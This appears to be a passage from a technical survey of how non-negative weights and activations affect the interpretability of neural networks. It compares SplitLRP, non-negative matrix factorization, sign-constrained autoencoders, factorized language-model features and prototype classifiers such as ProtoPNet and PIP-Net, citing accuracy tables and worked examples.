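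The table gives two of Zimmermann and Loho's measures for the networks VGG16 and ResNet18. "Pointing" is the share of images in which the most strongly marked pixel lies on the object. "Removal" measures how quickly the class score drops as the top 20 percent of pixels are replaced, most strongly marked first. Higher is better for both. They chose layers and settings on 50 images, separately for locating objects and for removal, and tested them on 566 others.

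| Method | VGG16 pointing | VGG16 removal | ResNet18 pointing | ResNet18 removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SplitCAM, chosen for location | 0.938 | 1.590 | 0.972 | 0.880 |
| SplitCAM, chosen for removal | 0.836 | 2.404 | 0.747 | 1.395 |
| LayerCAM, chosen for location | 0.855 | 2.191 | 0.971 | 0.890 |
| LayerCAM, chosen for removal | 0.798 | 2.474 | 0.865 | 1.428 |
| SplitLRP | 0.871 | 1.473 | 0.587 | 0.697 |
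| LRP at the first layer | 0.680 | 1.918 | 0.852 | 1.737 |
| Random marking | 0.458 | 1.585 | 0.440 | 1.067 |

With VGG16, SplitCAM located objects better than any rival method; the next best, guided backpropagation, scored 0.887. But with the same settings, removing the pixels SplitCAM marked lowered the class score barely more than removing random ones. Its maps found the object but didn't show which parts of it the network used. With ResNet18, SplitCAM's lead in locating objects was negligible, and SplitLRP was far behind ordinary LRP.

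The gains also depend on corrections that keep the numbers manageable. Without them, activations in the late layers of VGG16 reached about 10¹⁸, and SplitLRP's maps were almost entirely white. Zimmermann and Loho therefore rescale large activations and adjust the streams so that their difference matches the original network. They also subtract a shared part from the gradients, and a setting α controls its size. At α = 0 they subtract nothing, and at α = 0.5 only a multiple of the original gradient is left.

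With the VGG16 settings chosen for location, SplitCAM's pointing score was 0.868 at α = 0.5, 0.938 at 0.4 and 0.613 at 0.3. For a simpler method that uses only the gradients, the score was 0.898 at 0.5 and 0.956 at 0.35, but 0.401 at 0, which is below the score for random marking. The best maps therefore come from mixing the original gradient with some information from the split, not from the two non-negative streams used unchanged.

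A more serious problem with SplitLRP is that its ranking of pixels barely depends on the network's last layers, so it cannot explain why the network chose one class over another. When Zimmermann and Loho replaced the weights of VGG16's last three layers with random numbers, the rank correlation between the original and new SplitLRP maps was at least 0.999, although a measure of visual similarity fell to about 0.5. For SplitCAM, the rank correlation fell to between 0.10 and 0.73, depending on the settings.

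Zimmermann and Loho blame the rapid growth of gradients in the streams. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, had found the same failure in several methods that pass only positive relevance backwards, and they proved why it happens. Suppose each layer has two units, and each unit passes two thirds of its relevance to one unit below and one third to the other. Relevance starting in one unit is split 67 to 33 after one layer, 52 to 48 after three, and almost evenly after six, whichever unit it started in. Under mild conditions, a long product of non-negative matrices converges to a matrix that gives the same pattern for every starting point. Sixt and colleagues conclude that negative relevance is crucial for avoiding this convergence. Banning subtraction can thus make an explanation less specific, much as units in deep non-negative networks become increasingly alike.

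### Training two streams from the start

Designers can also train the two streams together. *CDiNN* (2021) introduced a model that is the difference of two input-convex networks. Zimmermann and Loho cite it as a forerunner of their own model, and they trained several versions of theirs on the MNIST handwritten digits. In some versions, the second stream receives the inverted image 1 − x. The table gives the median accuracy in percent over ten runs for a fully connected and a convolutional network.

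| Model | Fully connected | Convolutional |
|---|---|---|
| One unrestricted network | 98.39 | 99.19 |
| One monotone network | 98.30 | 98.50 |
| One input-convex network | 98.36 | 99.16 |
| Difference of two unrestricted networks | 98.47 | 97.94 |
| Difference of two monotone networks | 98.55 | 98.06 |
| The same, second input inverted | 98.54 | 98.28 |
| Difference of two input-convex networks | 98.56 | 97.94 |
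| The same, second input inverted | 98.58 | 98.17 |

The difference of two non-negative networks performed slightly better than an unrestricted network when the networks were fully connected, and about a percentage point worse when they were convolutional. The sign constraint does not explain that drop, since the difference of two unrestricted convolutional networks did no better.

The two streams took on different roles when the second one received the inverted image. In the input-convex version, the first stream's gradients followed the strokes that were present, and the second stream's gradients marked where strokes were missing. For an image of a 3, the second streams for "6", "8" and "9" were sensitive to the gaps between the arches, where extra ink would have raised those digits' scores. The evidence consists of a few gradient images, and Zimmermann and Loho could not establish the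 same separation in the split versions of VGG16 and ResNet18.

Inverting the input also limits what the subtraction can do in the monotone version. Each digit's score is g(x) − h(1 − x), where g and h never fall as their inputs rise. Adding ink never lowers g(x) or raises h(1 − x), so it never lowers the score. Missing ink can therefore count against a digit, but ink in the wrong place can do so only by raising the scores of other digits. In the input-convex version, the first layer's weights can have either sign, so the design doesn't guarantee the separation seen in the images.

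### Separating the signs in an ordinary network

In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) left the network unchanged and separated its positive and negative effects afterwards. For each of 50,000 ImageNet photographs, they estimated how much each channel of ResNet-50 contributed to the highest class score. With ReLU, a channel's activation is never negative, but its contribution can be negative if the activation lowers the score through later layers.

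In the early layers, channels with large positive contributions in some parts of an image also tended to have large negative ones in others. This correlation weakened with depth, so ordinary training partly separates positive and negative contributions without any constraint. Melander and colleagues suggest that early channels detect edges and textures, whose signals overlap, and that these channels need both signs to remove the overlap.

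Melander and colleagues then looked for groups of channels that act together, allowing only non-negative weights within a group. For the class "black widow", removing 2 percent of the channels, chosen from the two groups most closely associated with it, greatly reduced accuracy on that class and left other classes largely unaffected. The groups are based only on positive contributions, so they omit the suppression that Hesse and colleagues found to be widespread. Melander and colleagues' formula also sums a channel's contributions across the image before taking the positive part, so a channel with +5 in one place and −4.9 in another counts as 0.1, which hides the cancellation.

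### Replacing sums with minimums and maximums

Max-plus networks avoid cancellation by not adding contributions together. In the version studied in *On the explainability of max-plus neural networks* (Enaieh, Fercoq and García Pedrero, 2026), each pixel x enters as two copies, a positive multiple of x and a negative one. Each hidden unit adds an offset to every copy and outputs the smallest result. Each class score is the largest of the hidden units' outputs, again after adding offsets. Minimums and maximums never fall when their inputs rise, so only the negative copy lets a higher pixel value count against a class. Because a minimum is not convex, these networks can approximate any function of bounded slope on a bounded domain.

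Before training, each hidden unit stores one example image, and its output depends on the pixel that matches worst. If the stored pixels are 0.2 and 0.9 and the new image has 0.3 and 0.5, the differences are 0.1 and −0.4. The smallest of these differences and their negatives is −0.4, so the second pixel alone sets the result, and a better match on the first can't compensate. After training, the hidden units can no longer be interpreted as comparisons with stored images, but a single hidden unit still determines each class score.

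Enaieh and colleagues used this structure to calculate how much each pixel would have to change before a unit of the other class matched the winning one. They tested the measure on small chest X-rays by graying out the pixels it ranked as most important. The model's average confidence started at about 0.8 and averaged 0.540 during the removal. A value near 0.5 means that the removed pixels mattered. When the general-purpose method SHAP ranked the pixels, the value was 0.559, and SHAP took 44 times as long. But SHAP reached 0.504 on an ordinary network of the same size, which classified about 85 percent of the 624 test images correctly, compared with about 78 percent for the max-plus network. Enaieh and colleagues show that a decision is easy to trace in a max-plus network, but they do not show that the model is easier to explain overall.

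### Where the subtraction goes

All of these methods for restoring negative evidence still use subtraction. Input doubling moves it to data preparation, where the designer computes 1 − x, and often to the bias as well. This is easy to follow if the features have clear meanings, because a person can check a feature such as "no wing bar" in a photograph.

The two-stream split moves subtraction to the last step. Every ReLU network can be written this way, including those that people cannot follow, so the form alone does not make a network understandable. Without rescaling, VGG16's final score would be a tiny difference between two enormous totals, as with the bird model's crown and head but on a far larger scale.

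The totals also have no fixed meaning, because adding the same amount to both leaves the score unchanged. In the XOR example, the input (1, 1) had 4 points in each stream. Subtracting 2 from both streams for every input leaves (1, 1) with 2 points in each, and the streams become x₁ + x₂ and 2 ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), the two terms of the original formula. A designer who wanted to present the streams as evidence for and against a class would first need a reason to prefer one division over the others.

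## Do non-negative weights produce features that people can recognise?

An itemized score helps readers only if they know what each item stands for. In an image classifier, most features are created during training, and nobody names them in advance. The hope that non-negative weights make such features recognizable goes back to 1999, when Lee and Seung decomposed images of faces. Their method recovers real parts under certain conditions, but photographs rarely meet those conditions. Most of the later evidence from neural networks comes from researchers inspecting pictures of the features in their own networks.

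### How non-negative matrix factorization works

Let X be a matrix with one image in each column. Non-negative matrix factorization approximates X by a product WH, where the columns of W are the basis images and each column of H lists how much of each basis image goes into one of the original images. *The Why and How of Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (Friedrich, 2019) describes the usual goal as minimizing the sum of squared differences between X and WH, with no negative entries in W or H.

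With W fixed, the best H solves a non-negative least squares problem like the one described earlier, and the same is true of W with H fixed. Many algorithms therefore alternate between the two. Lee and Seung's version multiplies each entry by a ratio:

H ← H × (WᵀX) / (WᵀWH)

W ← W × (XHᵀ) / (WHHᵀ)

Here ᵀ swaps rows and columns, and the multiplication and division outside the parentheses work entry by entry. For an entry of H, the numerator measures how well a basis image matches the picture, and the denominator measures how well it matches the current reconstruction. If a picture has pixel values of 4 and 2, the basis images are (1, 0) and (1, 1), and both amounts start at 1, then the reconstruction is (2, 1), half as bright as the picture. The ratios are 4/2 and 6/3, so both amounts double and the reconstruction becomes exact.

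Multiplying a positive entry by a ratio of non-negative numbers can't make it negative, so the update rule needs no clipping. According to Friedrich, the error never rises, but progress is slow, and an entry can get stuck at zero even if a positive value would reduce the error. Resetting such entries to a small positive number fixes this. No known algorithm finds the best factorization quickly in every case, so in practice people accept a good solution, and different starting values can lead to different basis images.

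### Why faces come apart into pieces

Lee and Seung learned 49 basis images from 2,429 face photographs, each 19 by 19 pixels. The basis images showed several versions of mouths, noses and other facial parts, in different places or shapes, and each face combined only some of them. They derived their measure of error from a model of noise in the pixels, but squared error gave similar results.

An example with two-pixel drawings shows why the parts separate. One pixel lights up if a figure raises its left arm, the other if it raises its right. The three drawings in the collection are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). Principal component analysis finds the patterns (1, 1) and (1, −1), which represent "both arms" and "left arm minus right arm" rather than individual arms. To draw the left arm alone, it adds half of each pattern, and the second cancels the right arm in the first.

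Non-negative factorization with two basis images must return (1, 0) and (0, 1), apart from their order and brightness. The drawing (1, 0) is blank in the second pixel, and nothing can be subtracted, so any basis image that contributes to it must also be blank there. The same reasoning applies to (0, 1). The factorization separates the two parts because each appears without the other in some drawing.

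Lee and Seung's third method, vector quantization, shows that avoiding negative numbers is not enough to learn the parts of a face. It never subtracts anything, but it learns whole faces because it represents each face by a single basis image, a kind of average face. To find parts, a method must be able to combine several basis images in one picture.

### When the parts are the real ones

The argument about blank pixels fails if no pixel is ever blank. Brightening the three drawings by 0.5 gives (1.5, 0.5), (0.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 1.5). The basis images (1, 0) and (0, 1) still work, but so do (1, 1/3) and (1/3, 1), each of which shows one arm with a faint copy of the other. Many pairs in between also work. Donoho and Stodden proved more generally, in *When Does Non-Negative Matrix Factorization Give a Correct Decomposition into Parts?*, that if every pixel in every image is above some positive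 value, the data have many different exact factorizations.

They also proved that the solution is unique, apart from order and brightness, under three conditions:

- Every image is a sum of parts in various positions, with no negative amounts.
- Each part has, for each of its positions, a pixel that nothing else lights up.
- The collection contains every combination of positions.

To test the theorem, Donoho and Stodden drew 256 stick figures with the same fixed torso, one for each combination of four limbs in four positions. Lee and Seung's program recovered all 16 limb positions, but traces of the torso appeared in several of them. The torso violates the theorem's conditions because it never moves. Every figure has exactly four limbs, so the program can reproduce the torso equally well by attaching a quarter of its brightness to every limb position or all of it to the four positions of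 one arm, and the data can't settle which is right.

Photographs of real faces are far from meeting these conditions. A pixel can show a nose in one photograph and a cheek in another, and no collection has every combination of eyes, noses and mouths. Factorization could still succeed on such data, but the theorem gives no reason to expect it. In *Deep Learning of Part-based Representation of Data Using Sparse Autoencoders*, Hosseini-Asl, Zurada and Nasraoui (2016) applied factorization to the ORL collection, which has 400 photographs of 40 people with varied lighting and expressions. Most of the resulting basis images were whole faces.

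Their own autoencoder, which penalizes negative weights without forbidding them, produced features in which they could make out eyes, noses and mouths. They blame factorization's failure on its strict constraint. But when they made the penalty up to a hundred times stronger, and therefore closer to a strict constraint, the features became smaller parts of faces rather than whole faces. A more likely explanation is that the autoencoder also had a penalty that kept most hidden units inactive, which the factorization lacked.

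### Networks with non-negative weights

Chorowski and Zurada compared the patterns that their constrained network learned with those from an ordinary network, principal component analysis and non-negative factorization. Hosseini-Asl and colleagues report that making the network more transparent slightly reduced its accuracy. They add that the method is hard to apply to deep networks, because it starts from random weights instead of training each layer separately first.

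Their own method first trains each layer as an autoencoder with the penalty on negative weights, then puts a softmax classifier on top. The table compares it with an ordinary sparse autoencoder, which has the same penalty on active units but treats positive and negative weights alike. The 2018 rows show Ayinde and Zurada's later version, which uses a stronger penalty that leaves fewer negative weights. The figures are accuracies in percent after *fine-tuning*, a final round of training for the whole network.

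| Data | Ordinary sparse autoencoder | Penalty on negative weights |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, 2016 | 97.29 | 97.91 |
| Photographs of toys, 2016 | 87.26 | 87.76 |
| Reuters news stories, 2016 | 78.60 | 81.15 |
| Handwritten digits, 2018 | 97.7 | 97.4 |
| Photographs of toys, 2018 | 81.4 | 81.2 |

On images, the penalty raised accuracy in one paper and lowered it in the other, by less than one percentage point each time. The two papers used slightly different architectures and inputs, so the reversal suggests that such details affect accuracy about as much as the penalty does. The penalty's advantage on news stories is larger, but it comes from a network with only 15 hidden units.

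The 2016 figures also come from a network that was only partly constrained. During fine-tuning, Hosseini-Asl and colleagues penalized negative weights only in the softmax layer, and 5.76 percent of the first layer's weights became negative. Before fine-tuning, while the hidden layers still had their constrained weights, accuracy on the digits was 84.83 percent, compared with 52.81 percent for the ordinary autoencoder. At that stage, neither network's hidden layers had learned anything about classes.

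In both papers, the evidence that the features are interpretable is the researchers' own reading of them. The researchers measured how sparse the weights were and how well the network reconstructed its inputs but, unlike those in some later studies of factorized concepts, they did not ask other people to identify the features. Such readings can be inconsistent. Hosseini-Asl and colleagues describe their digit features as more localized than those of non-negative factorization, but a few lines later they call the factorized features more local than their own, and therefore harder to recognize as strokes or parts of digits. If the second description is right, a feature can be too small for people to recognize.

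For the news stories, they listed the 20 words with the strongest connections to each hidden unit and showed the seven most distinct of the 15 units. One is easy to name because its list begins with "grain", "wheat", "crop" and "corn". The unit they link to company acquisitions has "merger" and "asset" on its list, but also "barrel" and "barley".

Ayinde and Zurada give the most detailed reading of a network, following an image of a 2 from unit to unit through a small network for the digits 1, 2 and 6. They chose ten units per layer because a network for all ten digits would need more, which might make it harder to interpret. They describe the small network's accuracy only as "reasonably good". They also explained errors in a similar network for photographs of toys, with hidden layers of ten and five units. It classified two images of four-legged animals as airplanes, with probabilities of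 0.57 and 0.60, and they found that no hidden unit had responded strongly to the animals' features. These demonstrations are useful, but a network with ten units per layer is easier to follow than a larger one, whatever the signs of its weights.

### The same network with and without the constraint

Chu, Hu and colleagues (2018) compared constrained and unconstrained networks more directly in *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks*. Their method, OpenBox, uses the fact that a ReLU network is linear as long as the same units stay active. The units active for a given image therefore determine a single linear classifier, whose weights can be displayed as a picture of the pixels that support each class. These pictures are exact, whereas many explanation methods only approximate the network.

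They trained networks with ten hidden units to tell ankle boots from bags, an easy task, and coats from pullovers, a harder one. Each task had 8,000 training images and 6,000 test images. The constrained versions used Chorowski and Zurada's method, which requires weights to be sparse as well as non-negative. For comparison, they also trained *logistic regression*, a linear model that computes a single score. The table gives the percentage of test images classified correctly.

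| Model | Boots or bags | Coats or pullovers |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 99.7 | 83.9 |
| Logistic regression, constrained | 77.6 | 69.8 |
| Logistic regression, constrained, classes swapped | 98.9 | 79.1 |
| Network | 99.9 | 86.8 |
| Network, constrained | 99.9 | 86.7 |

The constraint barely reduced the networks' accuracy but greatly reduced the linear model's, probably because they have different numbers of scores. In the constrained linear model, a bright pixel can only raise the score of one class, so accuracy depends heavily on which class that is. Swapping the classes raised accuracy on boots and bags by 21 points. The network has a score for each class and compares them with softmax, so a pixel can count against "coat" by raising the score for "pullover".

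Chu and colleagues, again relying on their own judgement, found the unconstrained network's pictures for coats and pullovers cluttered, while the constrained network's clearly showed the collar and breast of a coat and the shoulders of a pullover. Part of the improvement follows from the design. If every weight in a ReLU network is non-negative, so is every weight in the linear classifiers it contains, and the pictures have no negative regions to clutter them.

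One of their results is a count, so it doesn't depend on visual judgement. On the training images of boots and bags, the unconstrained network used 78 different linear classifiers and the constrained one used only 3, so a reader has far fewer pictures to examine. For coats and pullovers, the number fell only from 23 to 18.

### Sign or sparsity?

Chu and colleagues required sparse and non-negative weights together, so we can't tell from their comparison which requirement made the pictures clearer. An earlier paper, *Efficient online learning of a non-negative sparse autoencoder* (Lemme, Reinhart and Steil, 2010), separates the two effects better. It trained networks with 100 hidden units to reproduce handwritten digits, and the versions differed only in how they treated negative weights. All of them adjusted their hidden units to be rarely active, and none had a separate penalty for dense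 weights.

The table's measure of sparseness is 0 if all entries have the same size and 1 if only one entry is nonzero.

| Treatment of negative weights | Reconstruction error | Sparseness of weights | Sparseness of activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.0107 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Weak penalty | 0.0149 | 0.94 | 0.35 |
| Full penalty | 0.0151 | 0.93 | 0.35 |

Discouraging negative weights made the weights much sparser, even though nothing else in the training favored sparse weights. The activations became slightly less sparse. The reconstruction error rose by about 40 percent, and almost all of the change came with the weak penalty. The sparsity of the weights therefore comes partly from the sign constraint, as the earlier analysis of zero weights predicts.

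However, sparse weights need not form recognisable parts. Lemme and colleagues describe the areas that their units respond to as "blob-like", and people are unlikely to name a blob as part of a digit. Sparse activations alone don't produce parts either. The ordinary autoencoder of Hosseini-Asl and colleagues had sparse activations, but its features were mostly blurred digits or large pieces of digits. None of these experiments isolates the effect of sign, which would require comparing non-negative weights with signed weights that are equally sparse.

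### Constraining activations instead of weights

Recent work more often restricts the signs of *activations*, the values that units output, and lets the weights take either sign. An ordinary ReLU layer has non-negative activations, but its features can still subtract inputs. For example, a ReLU unit with weights of 1 on the crown and −1 on the head compares the two measurements, which a unit with non-negative weights can't do.

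Non-negative activations can still make features more distinct if training depends on similarity. A common measure of similarity multiplies two lists of activations entry by entry and adds up the products. If activations can be negative, two images can share every feature and still have a similarity of zero, because the products can cancel. For example, (1, 1) and (1, −1) give 1 − 1 = 0. Without negative values, the similarity is zero only if the images share no active feature. Training that lowers the similarity between unrelated images therefore leads to lists with many zeros.

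Allowing negative values also leaves the choice of features arbitrary. Rotating the lists (1, 0) and (0, 1) by 45 degrees gives about (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). This keeps all similarities the same but makes each feature a mixture of the original two. Banning negative values rules out this rotation.

*Sparse CLIP* (2026) modifies CLIP, a network that learns to give an image and its caption similar activations. The modified network has many more output features and passes them through ReLU, which makes them non-negative. The paper attributes the resulting sparsity to the non-negative outputs and cites a proof that this kind of training is equivalent to non-negative matrix factorization. The weights that compute the features can still be positive or negative.

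The same principle can describe how people judge objects. Suppose people see three objects at a time and pick the odd one out. A researcher can give each object a list of non-negative numbers and adjust the lists until the two objects with the most similar lists tend to be the pair that people kept together. Each position in the lists is a dimension, and there is good reason to expect these dimensions to match human concepts because they are fitted to human judgements.

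Fitting such lists to a network's choices would let researchers compare the network with people. But the network could still group objects differently than people do, even if each of its dimensions were easy to name.

### Factorizing the activations of language models

Researchers also use factorization to look for features inside language models. Non-negative matrix factorization needs non-negative data, but language models' activations can be negative. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of methods for analyzing networks, warns that converting the activations to non-negative values first may distort their structure. Most studies therefore use *semi-non-negative factorization*, in which the amounts in H are non-negative but the features in W can include negative values.

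Requiring only the amounts to be non-negative gives up half of the original constraint. Donoho and Stodden point out that non-negative amounts alone never determine the features. In the two-pixel drawings, the features (1, −0.2) and (−0.2, 1) also reproduce every drawing using positive amounts. To draw the left arm alone, the method adds about 1.04 of the first feature and 0.21 of the second, which cancel in the second pixel. The method therefore needs another criterion to select the features.

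In *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025) factorized activations from three families of language models into 100 to 400 features, each a combination of units. They made each feature sparse by keeping only the 1 percent of its entries that were largest in magnitude, whether positive or negative. They then had another language model describe each feature from the text that activated it most and write five sentences that fit the description and five that did not. More than three quarters of the features matched the fitting sentences better than the others.

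Shafran and colleagues also tested whether features influence what a model writes. They amplified one feature at a time while the model continued the words "I think that", and a language model graded how well the text expressed the feature's concept and how fluent it was. The factorized features scored higher in every layer tested than those of *sparse autoencoders*, the standard tool for extracting features. This measure of interpretability relies mostly on the language model's grades, which had a rank correlation of 0.8 with human grades on 50 examples.

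The sign constraint can't explain this advantage, because the sparse autoencoders have the same constraint. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) describes how they also rebuild activations by adding non-negative amounts of features whose entries can have either sign. The effect of sparsity is easier to see, since Shafran and colleagues varied it. Keeping 1 percent of the entries gave better control over the text than keeping 5 or 10 percent in all five layers they compared. But detection scores were higher with 10 percent than with 1 percent in four of six layers. The differences were small compared with the variation between features.

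They tested fewer than 500 features at a time, and the survey notes that systematic comparisons with sparse autoencoders at large scale remain limited.

Their study of weekdays shows how much subtraction remains inside such features. In GPT-2 Large, an older language model, amplifying the units shared by the features for all seven days raised the raw score of every day's name by 4.7 to 6.0. Amplifying the units found only in the feature for Sunday raised the score for "Sunday" by 2.6 and lowered the scores for the other six days by 0.4 to 2.0. Although the model's activations are a sum of non-negative amounts of these features, adding more of one day's feature can still lower the other days' scores.

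## Image classifiers that only add points

Image classifiers turn features into a decision by scoring each class, and designers disagree about whether a feature should ever lower a score. ProtoPNet discourages such subtraction and PIP-Net rules it out, while NP-ProtoPNet and Classification-By-Components deliberately use negative evidence.

### ProtoPNet's negative weights

ProtoPNet divides a photograph into a grid of 7 × 7 patches and compares each patch with 2,000 prototypes, ten for each of 200 bird species. If d is the distance between a patch and a prototype in the network's internal representation, their similarity is log((d² + 1)/(d² + ε)), where ε is a small constant. With ε = 0.0001, a perfect match scores 9.2 and a patch at a distance of 1 scores 0.7. The model keeps the highest score for each prototype. For each species, it then multiplies these scores by that species' weights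 and adds up the products.

Chen and colleagues illustrate this with a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker. The bird's head had a similarity of 6.499 to one of the species' prototypes, which, multiplied by a weight of 1.180, contributed 7.669 points. The wing contributed 4.392 × 1.127 = 4.950 points. The total for the red-bellied woodpecker was 32.736 points, compared with 16.886 for the red-cockaded woodpecker.

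Chen and colleagues initially fix the final weights at 1 between a prototype and its own species and −0.5 between it and the others. These values influence what the prototypes become during training. Suppose a patch of a clay-colored sparrow has a similarity of 4 to a Brewer's sparrow prototype. Brewer's sparrow gains 4 points and the clay-colored sparrow, the correct answer, loses 2, so its lead shrinks by 6. Training therefore pushes the prototypes towards patterns that other species lack. The negative weights aren't necessary at this stage, because weights of 1.5 and 0 would have exactly the same effect. Adding the same constant to a prototype's weights for all classes doesn't change the softmax output.

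Chen and colleagues then replace each prototype with the nearest patch from a training photograph of its species, so that people can look at it. After that, they adjust the final weights, with an L1 penalty on every weight between a prototype and another species. They want the model to rely less on ruling out other species, but they did not test whether people find such reasoning harder to follow. The penalty favors sparse weights and applies equally to positive and negative ones, so the model can still subtract points.

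ProtoPNet was tested on birds with six *backbones*, the image networks that compute the features. Its accuracy ranged from 3.5 percentage points below that of the corresponding ordinary network to 2.9 points above it.

### How PIP-Net computes a score

PIP-Net has no separate list of prototypes to compare patches with. Each output channel of its backbone serves as a prototype, and the model computes a score in four steps:

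1. The backbone produces a grid of 26 × 26 patches, with 768 numbers for each patch, one per possible prototype.
2. Within each patch, softmax turns the 768 numbers into shares that sum to 1. Ideally, one prototype gets nearly the whole share.
3. For each prototype, the model keeps the largest share found anywhere in the grid. This is the prototype's *presence score*, between 0 and 1.
4. The model multiplies each presence score by a non-negative weight for each class and adds up the products.

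The figures in the first two steps are for a ConvNeXt backbone. The older ResNet has a 28 × 28 grid and 2,048 channels.

Nauta and colleagues give the presence scores 0.9, 0, 0, 0.1, 0.8 and 1 as an example. The weights in the following table are invented to complete the calculation.

| Prototype | Presence | Weight for A | Weight for B | Weight for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
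| 2 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

Class A scores 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 2 + 0.8 × 5 = 9.6, class B scores 5 and class C scores 0. Because the third step keeps only the largest share, a second wing bar elsewhere in the photograph would add nothing. Nauta and colleagues acknowledge that the model is unsuitable when two classes differ only in the number of parts.

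### How PIP-Net learns its prototypes and weights

Nauta and colleagues first train the prototypes without class labels. They alter each training image in two ways that a person would consider minor, and reward the network for assigning matching patches to the same prototype. To compute the loss for a pair of patches, they multiply the two patches' shares for each prototype, add up the products, and take −log of the sum. If both patches are split 0.5 and 0.5 between two prototypes, the loss is 0.69. If both are split 0.9 and 0.1, it is 0.20, and it reaches 0 only when both patches belong entirely to the same prototype. Assigning every patch to one prototype would also bring the loss to 0, so a second loss requires each prototype to appear somewhere in every batch of images.

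The class weights come next. During this stage, PIP-Net replaces each class's score s with log(s² + 1) before applying softmax. The exponential in softmax undoes the logarithm, so the probability of class k is

(sₖ² + 1) / (the sum of s² + 1 over all classes).

In the earlier example with scores of 1.2, 6.5 and 2.1, plain softmax gives the second class a probability of 0.98, so reducing the other two scores would lower the training loss very little. PIP-Net's formula gives a probability of only 0.85, so removing weights that support the wrong classes still lowers the loss. This helps make the weights sparse.

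The formula also depends on the sign constraint, because it squares the scores and would otherwise count a score of −6.5 as much as one of 6.5. Unlike plain softmax, it gives different probabilities if every score rises by the same amount, so training can't freely replace evidence against one class with equal support for all the others.

After training, PIP-Net uses the plain sums, without the logarithm or softmax.

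### Abstaining and finding several classes

Softmax gives the classes probabilities that add up to 1, even when a photograph shows none of them. PIP-Net's class scores are plain sums that can all be close to zero, and Nauta and colleagues treat that result as a decision to abstain. They avoided common ways of rescaling the presence scores because some change zeros to other numbers and others make one prototype's score depend on the rest.

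Forbidding negative weights also has the practical advantage that two classes can score highly at once. If a photograph shows a cat and a dog in different places, the cat's patches add points for its breed without taking any from the dog's. With a weight of −0.5 towards other classes, each animal would lower the other's score.

Nauta and colleagues tested abstention by choosing a threshold for each class so that the model accepted 95 percent of images of the kind it had learned. The table shows the percentage of unfamiliar images the model wrongly accepted.

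| Trained on | Pets accepted | Birds accepted | Cars accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | – | 12.9 | 0.9 |
| Birds | 8.1 | – | 1.1 |
| Cars | 5.6 | 7.8 | – |

A bird classifier may not give low scores to a photograph of something new, because the shares in each patch must still sum to 1 across the prototypes. The model abstains only if those shares are spread thinly or go to prototypes with no weight. A photograph of an unlisted bird species would be a harder test than a photograph of a car.

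Other prototype models, including some without the sign constraint, can also recognize when an image is unfamiliar. Saralajew and colleagues attribute this to how many of these models measure similarity. An image far from every prototype has low similarity to all of them, so no class receives much support.

### Accuracy, size and clarity of the prototypes

Nauta and colleagues compared PIP-Net with published results for earlier models. ProtoPool, a descendant of ProtoPNet, lets classes share prototypes. The last column counts the prototypes involved in a single decision across all classes.

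| Data | Model | Accuracy (%) | Prototypes in the model | Prototypes per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 bird species | PIP-Net, ConvNeXt | 84.3 | 495 | 10 |
| | PIP-Net, ResNet | 82.0 | 731 | 12 |
| | ProtoPNet | 79.2 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| | ProtoPool | 85.5 | 202 | 202 |
| 196 car models | PIP-Net, ConvNeXt | 88.2 | 515 | 9 |
| | PIP-Net, ResNet | 86.5 | 669 | 11 |
| | ProtoPNet | 86.1 | 1,960 | 1,960 |
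| | ProtoPool | 88.9 | 195 | 195 |
| 37 breeds of cats and dogs | PIP-Net, ConvNeXt | 92.0 | 172 | 4 |

PIP-Net's main advantage is that its explanations are short. On birds, 99.3 percent of the ConvNeXt version's final weights are zero, which leaves about five prototypes per species. On average, four of them are present when the model predicts that species. Its accuracy is competitive but not the highest. On a broader collection of 158 kinds of objects, PIP-Net reached 85 percent, compared with 91 percent for an ordinary ConvNeXt.

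Nauta and colleagues also measured whether each prototype corresponds to one body part. For each prototype, they took the ten best-matching patches and calculated how often the same part appeared in them. On test images of birds, this *purity* was 0.93 for PIP-Net with ConvNeXt, 0.65 for PIP-Net with ResNet, and 0.46 for ProtoPNet with ResNet. Changing the backbone made a larger difference than changing from ProtoPNet to PIP-Net. PIP-Net also differs from ProtoPNet in its pretraining, so we can't tell from these figures how much the non-negative weights contributed.

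Prototypes can be confusing even when their average purity is high. *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) reports that users often encounter PIP-Net prototypes without a clear meaning, because one prototype responds to several concepts. It proposes letting users split such a prototype into separate ones.

### Two designs that use negative evidence

NP-ProtoPNet uses negative weights to reach its answers partly by elimination. If a prototype's negative weights are the same for every other class, they make the model more confident without giving it new information. Suppose four species have one prototype each, and a photograph has similarities of 0.1 to A, B and C and 0.6 to D. With weights of 1 towards a prototype's own species and 0 towards the others, D leads A by 0.5. If the weights towards other species are −1, D scores 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3 and A scores 0.1 − 0.8 = −0.7, so the lead doubles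 to 1. Weights of 2 and 0 would also double the lead. Negative weights are more useful when a pattern counts against one species in particular, as in the earlier example with 200 species.

Classification-By-Components, or CBC, treats the required absence of a pattern as a probability. In the version by Saralajew and colleagues, the probability of a class is

p = the sum over all components of b × [r × d + (1 − r) × (1 − d)].

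A component is a pattern like a prototype, and d is the probability that the image contains it. For each class, r is the probability that the component should be present, and b is the component's share of the decision. The shares for a class sum to 1.

Saralajew and colleagues show a trained model that recognizes a vermilion flycatcher partly by its pointed beak and partly by the absence of a cardinal's broad beak. Suppose the pointed beak has a share of 0.6 and must be present (r = 1), while the broad beak has a share of 0.4 and must be absent (r = 0).

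| Photograph | d for pointed beak | d for broad beak | Probability of flycatcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flycatcher | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.90 |
| Cardinal | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.16 |
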